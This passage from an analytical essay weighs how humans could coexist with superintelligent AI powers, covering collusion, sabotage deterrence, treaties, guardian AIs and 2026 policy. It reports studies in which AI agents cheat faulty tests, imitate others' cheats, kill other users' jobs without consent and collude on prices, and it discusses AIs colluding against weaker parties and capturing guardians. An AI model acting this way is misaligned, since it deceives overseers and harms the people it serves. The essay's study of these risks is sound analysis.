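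Binding promises can also be unfair. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which in this game is 1,000. A stronger power could therefore submit a program that attacks on the toss of a coin and requires the weaker side never to resist. The weaker side would average 1,500 and the stronger 4,000. The weaker side would do better to accept, since refusing would leave it with 1,000.

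### Agreements at human expense

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. They come into conflict when their goals differ and they fail to reach an agreement. They collude when they cooperate against the interests of others. A technology that lets AIs trust one another reduces conflict but makes collusion easier.

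Suppose two AI powers each hold 45 per cent of the basin's resources and the farmers hold 10. Either power could take the farmers' share, but the other might attack while it did so, so each leaves the farmers alone. If the powers could read each other's programs, they could agree to take the farmers' share together and end up with 50 per cent each. They could do this without merging their goals in a union by agreement, because a promise not to attack each other for an afternoon would be enough.

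The farmers couldn't easily join such a deal, because nobody can read a farmer's brain to check that she will keep her word. They could join by appointing an AI to promise on their behalf, provided that the others could read its code and that it really acted for the farmers.

Current AIs can already reach agreements of this general kind. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models soon set prices above the normal competitive level, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. High prices are much less serious than a seizure of land, but the customers who paid them had no part in the agreement.

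People who want AIs to police one another, as Brin does, have to prevent some kinds of trust among them while encouraging others. If human auditors could also use any method that let AIs inspect one another, side agreements between AIs would be harder to hide, at least while the auditors could understand what they were reading.

### Deterrence between AI powers

Powers that can't trust each other may still keep the peace out of fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could stop any state from using AI to dominate the rest. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

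If one state seemed close to a dominant AI, its rivals could start by spying on the project and quietly corrupting its software. If that failed, they could attack the power supply and finally bomb the data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and defend, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat is believable and that the great powers are already more or less in this position. They want governments to make the situation safer by building data centres away from cities, agreeing in advance which acts would bring which response, and allowing inspections.

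In the three-period example, humans attack because nothing less will stop their power from collapsing. Sabotage gives a threatened side a way to stop such a shift in power without an all-out attack, and a rival that expects sabotage may not attempt the shift at all.

Critics doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would deter states the way nuclear weapons do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise several objections in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), and three RAND researchers raise related ones in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before any attack, on uncertain evidence about someone else's research. It might strike too late, or bomb a harmless project and start a war. Sabotage may also only delay a rival, who can rebuild,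 go underground or spread the work over many sites.

Fast progress would make it much harder for rivals to respond in time. If spies and ministers needed three months to notice a project and agree on a response, a system that doubled in capability every month would be eight times as capable by the time they acted. Rivals might also miss progress that came from software alone.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfectly clear limits and that the alternatives look worse. States do often keep the peace under rules that neither side has fully spelled out, but they have usually had years to learn those rules, and even one mistake during an intelligence explosion might be disastrous.

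Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would at best protect states that are able to sabotage each other. It would work by preventing anyone from building a dominant superintelligence, so it offers little guidance on how to live beside one. A community with no spies, missiles or hackers could not threaten sabotage, so any protection it got from MAIM would be incidental.

### How groups of AI agents behave now

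All these models treat each side as a single mind. An actual AI power would probably consist of many agents, and a treaty would mean little if they didn't keep to it. Researchers published several experiments on groups of current agents in late 2026.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

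When that model's agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats only partly prevented more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

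Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. In small teams, warnings worked well if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but if the record already showed it as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

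Brin's scheme relies on AIs that report wrongdoing, and these results suggest that they have to report it quickly. The results also support his view that the AIs need to differ from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It isn't clear, though, that the other agents were following a bad example in a moral sense. The record also showed them how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly, and a working cheat with no name attached also tempted some agents working alone. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

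Agents can also fail without breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but they couldn't do both and had to choose between them.

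Teams made the more dangerous choice. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. With two older and weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one kind of team, therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour in another kind of team.

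The sepsis teams did worse largely because nobody took responsibility for the whole. Their members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss dying patients, or to fix it if they did. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best results came from making one agent responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and giving the whole team a written safety specification. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

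In both of those studies the agents worked for one employer. The river basin would be more like the set-up in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), where each agent served a different person and all of them drew on a limited resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a night's computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30 per cent if they could talk to each other and 7 per cent if they could not.

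Many of the agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI and Qwen models instead killed or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per trial. Those trials usually scored higher overall, even though people lost the results of their jobs.

One agent in charge of everything beat the group in all four settings, which seems to favour a single ruler, but Paliskara and colleagues also found that groups could catch up if they had a clear rule. In another setting, four agents competed to get their repairs into a shared program before a deadline. With Opus 5, the group achieved 81 per cent of the best result and the single agent 92 per cent. When the agents had a leader and an agreed order of priority, they reached 97 per cent, and Opus 5 agents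 did about as well with the order alone. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 group from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3.

Sometimes a small change is enough to help AI agents coordinate. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests sensibly without talking. Some groups did badly because their agents all reasoned alike. Giving each agent a different number raised one OpenAI model's average from 6 to 7.25 completed jobs out of 8, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about 5.

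### From current agents to superintelligence

These experiments show something about inattention, imitation and poor organisation. Better models might overcome some of these problems, although the sepsis results suggest that teams don't automatically become safer as their members become more capable. The experiments don't show whether trade or fear would keep the peace between AI powers, because the agents had no territory to lose, no long history with one another and no weapons.

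Agents that can't share a computing budget are unlikely to organise a conspiracy, but their clumsiness also shouldn't reassure us, because superintelligences might coordinate far better than people do. The danger to humans could then change from neglect to collusion, which would need different remedies. For example, a leader with authority over every agent helps a team that has lost track of its purpose, but would be a serious danger in a group that was plotting against its neighbours.

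It will probably still be necessary to test groups of AIs as well as individual ones. Developers now mostly test whether a single AI behaves well with a single user. But if none of the million agents in the industrial zone were responsible for the river, each could do its own job faultlessly and together they could still run the river dry in August, without any of them deciding to break the treaty.

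## What a cooperative arrangement on Earth would require

A treaty over the river would need someone to be accountable for the river. It would also have to settle what each world owns, who may leave, and who intervenes when a strong world breaks the rules. Several writers have designed arrangements in which very different communities live side by side. None is a full constitution for a planet with superintelligences, but each fails at a particular point, and those failures show fairly well what one would need.

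### The main designs

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that no single society could be best for everyone, so utopia should be a framework in which people found, join and leave many kinds of communities. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he also thought human relationships were too complicated for anyone to plan an ideal pattern, even if one existed. In this framework, a central authority would stop communities from invading each other, settle disputes they couldn't settle themselves, and protect everyone's right to leave.

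*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, turns a similar idea into a story. A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony writes its own charter, and a united government called UniGov keeps the peace.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an Earth divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones, where superintelligent AIs hold nearly all the power and recognise no law except private property. In another of his scenarios, a single AI dictator divides the planet into sectors for people with different tastes and religions.

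In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe, so that nobody has to compromise with anyone else's values. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans that would watch for dangerous technology and protect small city-states of like-minded people. In 2012 he developed this into an "AI Nanny", which would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

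| Design | Who lives in each system | Who guards the boundaries | How someone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | People who choose the same way of life | A minimal state | By right, if another community will have them |
| Alexander's Archipelago | Colonists who accept a charter | UniGov, with an army that every colony supports | With a free ticket from a UniGov embassy |
| Tegmark's zones | AIs, humans, or a mixture | The AIs, by respecting property | By buying or renting a place elsewhere |
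| Tegmark's sectors | People with similar tastes or beliefs | An AI dictator | By free and very fast transport |
| Yampolskiy's universes | One person, or a few who agree to share | A superintelligence that runs the physical world | By visiting other universes, or by "divorce" from a shared one |
| Goertzel's steward | Like-minded people in city-states | The steward | He doesn't say |

Most of these designs avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is protecting unenhanced humans who live beside independent superintelligences. Everyone in Nozick's and Alexander's communities is human. Goertzel's steward prevents anyone from building a mind that could compete with it, so no city-state has a neighbour stronger than the steward protecting it. The two live side by side only in Tegmark's zones, which give humans the least protection of any of these designs.

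### Claims that survive a tempting offer

Tegmark's human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on not to sell property there to non-humans. He doubts that the agreement would last. Very persuasive AIs could encourage campaigns to allow sales, and even a firm opponent of sales might give up a field to save a sick child. If a zone sold 1 per cent of its remaining land each year, it would have about 37 per cent left after a century, even if every seller was happy with the price.

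The valley would therefore need a claim that its current owners can't sell outright. The community could keep the title and let farmers lease out fields for a few years. That would restrict the farmer with the sick child, so the arrangement would also have to guarantee medical care; otherwise, she would bear the burden of everyone else's security.

The claims should also be to specific resources, such as electricity and computers. In Tegmark's mixed zones, most human landowners sell a little land to AIs in return for a permanent income. But money is a poor substitute for electricity if the price of electricity rises a thousandfold. The people in the simulated world need a steady supply of it to go on existing, and they need the computers they run on. If someone else owned the hall that houses them, that owner could end their world by switching the computers off. Without recognised claims,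 the farmers would have little to bargain with.

### Limits on what the worlds share

Property rights don't protect the air, so the industrial zone could stay on its own land and still heat the valley until the crops failed. If one colony's carbon emissions threaten another, UniGov tells the polluting colony to stop and sends the army if it refuses.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised AI agents that trade and work together, rather than in a single agent. They propose a controlled market for such agents, with a tax on the harm each does to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new.

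A tax may not be enough to restrain an economy that is growing very fast. If a tax starts at half the value the zone produces with each unit of energy, and that value doubles every month, then after ten months the tax takes only about 0.05 per cent of it, and the zone has little reason to use less energy. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity works better than a price when damage rises steeply past some point. Damage from waste heat probably does, so the basin would need a fixed cap on heat, and another on the water anyone takes in a dry month.

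### A ban on attack, with inspection

A ban on war is the simplest part of every design, but it would have to cover more than armies, because an AI that could persuade farmers to give up their land would not need to invade. Alexander's proposal lets each colony decide how much outside information it receives and forbids anyone to broadcast to it against its wishes. He had television and advertising in mind, but the rule would be far more useful against an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion.

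Someone also has to check that each world is keeping to the ban. Human inspectors would be far too slow. At the million-to-one ratio in Vinge's prison example, an hour's notice of a visit would give a mind in the zone 114 years to hide things. Automatic instruments would do better, particularly for monitoring power, heat and water, which are hard to conceal, but they would be much less useful for detecting advances in software.

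Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some warning thresholds secret, because an agent that knew a threshold could stay just below it. That makes sense for an auditor, but if the farmers don't know the threshold either, they can't tell whether the auditor is ignoring a breach.

UniGov can enforce its rules because its soldiers and opponents are all human, so an army from many colonies is stronger than an army from one. But volunteers from the valley would add nothing to a force restraining the industrial zone, so enforcement would have to come from machines, from other powerful worlds, or from the way people build things. For example, a water pipe too narrow to carry more than the quota would limit the zone's supply without soldiers, at least until the zone laid another pipe.

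A bond is another way to restrain someone stronger. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to post a bond before high-risk work and forfeit it if an independent AI found that they had acted maliciously or carelessly. If the zone could gain 100 by taking too much water, and inspectors caught half of all breaches, a bond worth more than 200 would mean that cheating lost the zone more than it gained on average. Whoever held the bond would still have to be strong enough to stop the zone from taking it back.

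### Exit that people can use

A right to leave does little for someone with nowhere to go, so UniGov runs a capital that admits anyone, and it will give a ship to people who want to start again elsewhere. Alexander concedes that there are no empty islands for them in the real world. He also doubts that exit rights achieve much by themselves. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, but few do so for political reasons, because their jobs, friends and families are where they already live.

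The right to leave restrains a community's rulers only if they need the people who would go. In one of Alexander's examples, factory owners treat workers better because the workers could go to a factory down the road. An automated economy would remove that reason to make concessions. The right to leave would still help those who left, but it might do nothing for those who stayed.

Nozick held that his framework was equivalent to a minimal state. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas replies that such a state would make a poor guardian. Its taxes might destroy communities that produce little surplus, and once it protected the right of exit it would have to decide what that right involved. For instance, letting a farmer who leaves take a share of the common land would make communal farming much harder, but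 refusing would leave her with nothing to live on. The farmers in the valley also produce little surplus, so the stronger worlds would have to pay most of the guarantor's costs, which would give them power over it.

Digital minds complicate exit further. When a simulated person moves to a computer in the city, the old operator may keep a copy, and that copy has not escaped. Full exit would require the operator to release every copy or, if the person agreed, delete it, and someone would have to check that this was done. Someone who uploads when moving from the valley to the city might also be unable to return, because they may no longer have a body.

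Yampolskiy suggests that people in personal universes should probably "forget" that they are living in a simulation, so that their surroundings still feel real. But someone who doesn't know there is an outside can't ask to leave. The guarantor could wake them from time to time and ask whether they wanted to continue, though this would partly spoil the illusion.

### People who can't leave

Children don't choose where they are born. UniGov runs a class in every colony that teaches children about the other colonies and how to reach an embassy, and it imposes strict laws on how parents raise them. Tegmark's AI dictator does something similar. Nozick saw that this creates a conflict, because a strict religious community might not want its children to learn about a much freer one a hundred miles away. There is no neutral way to settle this conflict. Still, it is hard to say that people live in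 a community by choice if it keeps them there only by keeping them ignorant of the alternatives.

Adults need some protection too. In Tegmark's sectors, the dictator enforces universal rules, such as a ban on harming others, and each sector adds local ones. Someone who breaks a local rule can accept the punishment or leave for good. The option to leave limits what a harsh sector can do to its members, but a woman who must choose between prison and never seeing her friends again is hardly free.

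The zones have no such minimum. Tegmark points out that their only law protects property, so a vindictive person could legally copy an enemy's uploaded mind and torture it in a virtual world. Yampolskiy would allow people to be as malevolent as they liked in their own universes. He treats the other inhabitants as characters with no inner life. If he is wrong about some of them, they could be victims with no way out.

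No reliable test shows whether a program can suffer, so a cautious guarantor would prohibit cruelty to any program that might plausibly feel it, which would rule out some harmless games. The guarantor would also have to watch continuously, because in a simulation running a million times faster than ordinary life, one day of unnoticed abuse could last more than 2,700 years for the victim. Continuous inspection would end any privacy the simulated world had, unless an automatic monitor could report cruelty without revealing anything else, and nobody has built one that people could trust to do that.

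### New worlds and new rules

Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* treats helping new communities form as the main purpose of Nozick's framework. On a full planet, new communities would have to get their land and energy from someone else. The treaty could hold some in reserve, or return land and energy to a common pool when leases expire. Without such a rule, the first generation would own everything, and later generations would have to live by its charters.

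Minds that can copy themselves make the same problem more extreme, so copies would have to divide their parent's share of energy. Votes should be divided the same way. Before the American Civil War, each new state added two senators, so Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one at about the same time to preserve the balance. If the industrial zone could split into ten zones with a vote each, it could win every election in the basin. It would be safer to give each new zone a tenth of the old vote.

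The rules also have to be open to change, because nobody drafting a treaty today could foresee every technology it would have to govern. But if amendment is easy, the strongest party will rewrite the treaty whenever it likes. Goertzel's steward could move towards a transformation of human life only if it and the vast majority of people agreed. The basin might require the consent of every world for changes to basic claims, and only a majority for other changes. Any waiting period should be set by the slowest world's clock, because a month that would seem longer than recorded history to a fast mind is barely enough notice for a farmer during the harvest.

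### A test against commons that have lasted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that people managed together, some of them for centuries. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she listed eight principles that the lasting arrangements shared.

| Ostrom's principle | What it would mean in the basin | Does it depend on similar power? |
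|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may take water, and from where | No |
| Rules that fit local conditions | The limit is lower in a dry August | No |
| Users help to change the rules | Farmers have a say in the quota | Largely |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | Farmers can check what the zone takes | Yes |
| Penalties start small and rise | A first breach costs a little, a tenth costs a lot | Yes |
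| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A local water court hears complaints within days | Partly |
| Outside authorities let users organise | The guarantor leaves the valley's own customs alone | No, but the authority has to show restraint |
| Larger systems work in layers | The valley, the basin and the planet each have their own rules | No |

The requirements above cover boundaries, limits, monitoring and amendment reasonably well, but they leave out graduated penalties and a cheap court. Both matter because most breaches will be accidents or disputes, and a guarantor that could only use force would either ignore them or overreact. Ostrom's list also includes a limit missing from the requirements so far, which is that the guarantor must let communities make their own rules. An authority that stopped the zone from flooding the valley but then told the farmers how to farm would break that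 limit.

Some of the principles worked because the users could watch one another. In parts of Spain, farmers took irrigation water in turn. The farmer waiting for water would notice if the one before him ran over time, and the one finishing would notice if the next started early, so they hardly needed a police force. They were also neighbours with similar fields, who would need one another's goodwill the following year. Each of Ostrom's own cases involved between about 50 and 15,000 people in a single country.

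A farmer could still read a gauge on the riverbank, because the river rises and falls at the same rate however fast nearby minds think, but she couldn't monitor what happened inside the zone's computers. Small fines also wouldn't deter someone enormously rich. The basin could instead impose penalties in water, cutting the zone's share next month by two litres for each extra litre it took this month. The penalty would grow with the offence, but somebody would still have to enforce it by closing the sluice.

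### Who guards the boundaries

Whoever closes the sluice must be able to do so even if the zone objects. If strength could be measured in units and added up, the zone might have 45, the city 35, the simulated world 15 and the valley 5. A guardian with 46 could stop the zone if the zone had no allies, but it would need more than 95 to protect the valley from the other three worlds together. Only a revolt by all four worlds, including the valley, could then defeat it. A guardian that strong would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or close to one, so the coexistence of many worlds may depend on a single dominant power.

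The guardian could be weaker if the simulated world and the valley always sided with it. It would then need only 61 units to stop the zone and the city together, although those two could still defeat it if it acted alone. This seems a better design than absolute supremacy, but it also makes the guardian very tempting to capture. If the zone gained control of the guardian, the two would have 106 units against 55 for everyone else.

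A limited AI guardian is the most direct solution. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* lists Tegmark's version, a "Gatekeeper" that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Goertzel's steward and AI Nanny have much the same purpose. But in the basin the superintelligences already exist. A guardian would have to keep improving itself to keep up with them, and each improvement would be another chance for its goals to change. Goertzel thought a steward would be easier to build because it would not keep improving itself.

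A guardian's makers could capture it before it started work. Goertzel expected that some power bloc would probably build one for its own ends, and he hoped for an international team or better political institutions instead. Once the guardian was running, whoever supplied its electricity or interpreted its instructions might gain control of it. Even a guardian that stayed independent could be wrong. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that no known method ensures that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". Someone may eventually find such a method, but it would be reckless to hand the planet to a guardian before then.

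Dividing the guardian into several bodies would help. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured. If all three must agree before using force, the chance that enough are captured to misuse it is only 0.1 per cent. But a single captured body could then block a rescue, and the chance that at least one is captured is about 27 per cent. If any two can act, the chance of a blocked rescue falls to about 3 per cent, but the chance of misuse rises to the same level. These figures hold only if the bodies are truly different, because three copies of one model could all fail together.

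Distance also limits how closely a guardian could supervise. Tegmark notes that a message takes about 0.1 seconds to cross the Earth and return, which could feel like four months to a small, fast AI. If a central guardian had to approve every decision in the zone, such AIs could experience long waits. To avoid this, it would have to place local guardians beside each world and make sure they stayed loyal to the treaty and not to the worlds they supervised.

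A treaty among powers doesn't require a supreme machine. In the example above, the other three worlds have 55 units between them, so they can restrain the zone if they all keep their word, but not if the city sides with the zone. The strongest members could therefore capture a treaty by making a side agreement, as Poland's neighbours did, or by funding and choosing the inspectors. A shift in power could also leave one side with no reason to keep its promise. If no member could ever break the treaty, it would itself count as a singleton, though one that its members had made together.

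A balance of power without a guarantor has no central office to capture. Tegmark asks why it should stay stable for millennia, when the AIs might merge or the most intelligent one might take over. Nozick's own book gives another reason for doubt. He imagined people with no state who hired rival agencies to protect them, and argued that one agency would come to dominate each area, or that evenly matched agencies would tire of fighting and accept a common judge. Something like a state would emerge without anyone planning it. He added that an agency that stopped others from enforcing their own rights should compensate them, for instance by protecting them itself. The farmers could appeal to that principle, but there would be no court to hear them under a balance of power.

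A treaty with a divided guardian looks like the least bad of these arrangements, because the powers could check the guardian and the guardian could make their treaty harder to break. But both would have to be in place before one power is strong enough to refuse.

### The dam above the valley

A dispute over energy shows how the parts would work together. To keep the basin from overheating, the treaty limits the four worlds to 10 gigawatts of heat in total. The zone may release 7 gigawatts, the city 2, the simulated world 0.9 and the valley 0.1. The zone wants another 180 megawatts.

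It could get them from a dam in the upper valley. If 100 cubic metres of water a second fell 200 metres, turbines would produce about that much power. Hydropower adds almost no heat, because the falling water would have warmed the river by roughly the same amount anyway. The dam would therefore fit under the cap, but its reservoir would flood most of the farms.

The other obvious source of power is the hall that runs the simulated world. Slowing that world by a fifth would free 180 megawatts, if its power use is proportional to its speed. The people inside wouldn't feel any slower, but a year of their lives would take fifteen months for everyone outside, and they would gradually fall behind in trade and politics. Cutting off the power altogether would be far more serious, because it would stop their lives rather than slow them.

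Without a guarantor, the zone would probably talk to the city. It might offer the city 40 megawatts from the dam to stay out of the argument. The city could refuse, perhaps because it feared being next, but nothing would oblige it to consider the farmers. They might receive generous compensation or none.

Under a treaty, the farmers could refuse to sell, because the title to the valley belongs to the community. The zone would then have to ask for something else. It might say it needed the power for emergency cooling, and inspectors would check. A court could suggest that the simulated world slow down for ten years in return for ownership of the hall and a backup supply. Its inhabitants would have to vote, so somebody would have to tell them they live in a simulation. If they refused too, the zone would have to do without the extra power, which would have added about 2.6 per cent to what it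 already has. If it built the dam anyway, the ruling would have an effect only if the city was willing to enforce it.

An AI guardian could stop construction at the start, but what it did next would depend on its instructions. Suppose the valley has 2,000 farmers and the simulated world has 10 million people who normally live at human speed. Slowing the simulated people by a fifth would deprive them of 2 million person-years of experience every year. A guardian that tried to maximise experienced life might flood the valley and rehouse the farmers. If it instead enforced agreed claims, it would leave both worlds alone and tell the zone to manage with what it had. A guardian that follows narrow rules is much safer for the weakest party than one that tries to do the most good, though the rules will sometimes produce a worse overall result.

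### What policy provided in 2026

At the end of 2026, governments were mainly trying to prevent people from losing control of AI rather than arranging to live beside it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Andy Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact has four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

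These aims mostly concern inspection. METR's visit to Anthropic showed that outside experts can learn a lot, but also that a company can prevent them from publishing most of the best evidence. A compact that gave inspectors a right to publish would be an advance. The proposal does not cover claims to land or energy, exit, or the treatment of digital minds.

It is also still only a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. That is surely right, since the two countries with the most powerful AI would have to both enforce and accept most of the restraint.

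The ability to step in also depends, for now, on human power over AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. If these methods stop working, a government that has promised to step in may be unable to do so.

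*Distributional AGI Safety* comes closer to a working set of rules. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when something looked dangerous, and antimonopoly measures would keep any group of agents from amassing too much computing power. On the guarantor problem, Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market needs some central enforcement, but warn that powerful people or the network of agents itself could capture it and use it as a weapon. They say the governors must remain accountable and incorruptible, but do not explain how to ensure this.

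*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the division of powers in economies run by AI agents. It also notes that showing each agent is safe does not show that the whole system is. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on certifying individual agents, because agents that each do their jobs faultlessly would all pass and could still drain the river together.

Both proposals are for agents that work in a human economy, so they give the agents duties but no territory. The market that Tomašev and colleagues describe even reverses the rule on exit, because its barriers are meant to keep agents in. This is sensible while people can't tell which agents are safe, but it would be a strange way to treat a mind that could suffer. A future treaty would need a procedure for deciding when an agent had become a resident.

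Boundaries between human and machine economies don't appear by themselves either. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the default as AI agents taking part in the existing human economy with no designed boundary. If that continues, the valley, the city and the industrial zone will begin as parts of one economy, not as separate worlds that need a treaty. People who want a separate world will have to create it from within an economy that machines already run.

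Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. A government that followed this principle could set up reserves for unenhanced people, cap energy use and inspect data centres. But it couldn't let an AI-run zone govern itself, so it would try to prevent the basin's treaty from becoming necessary.
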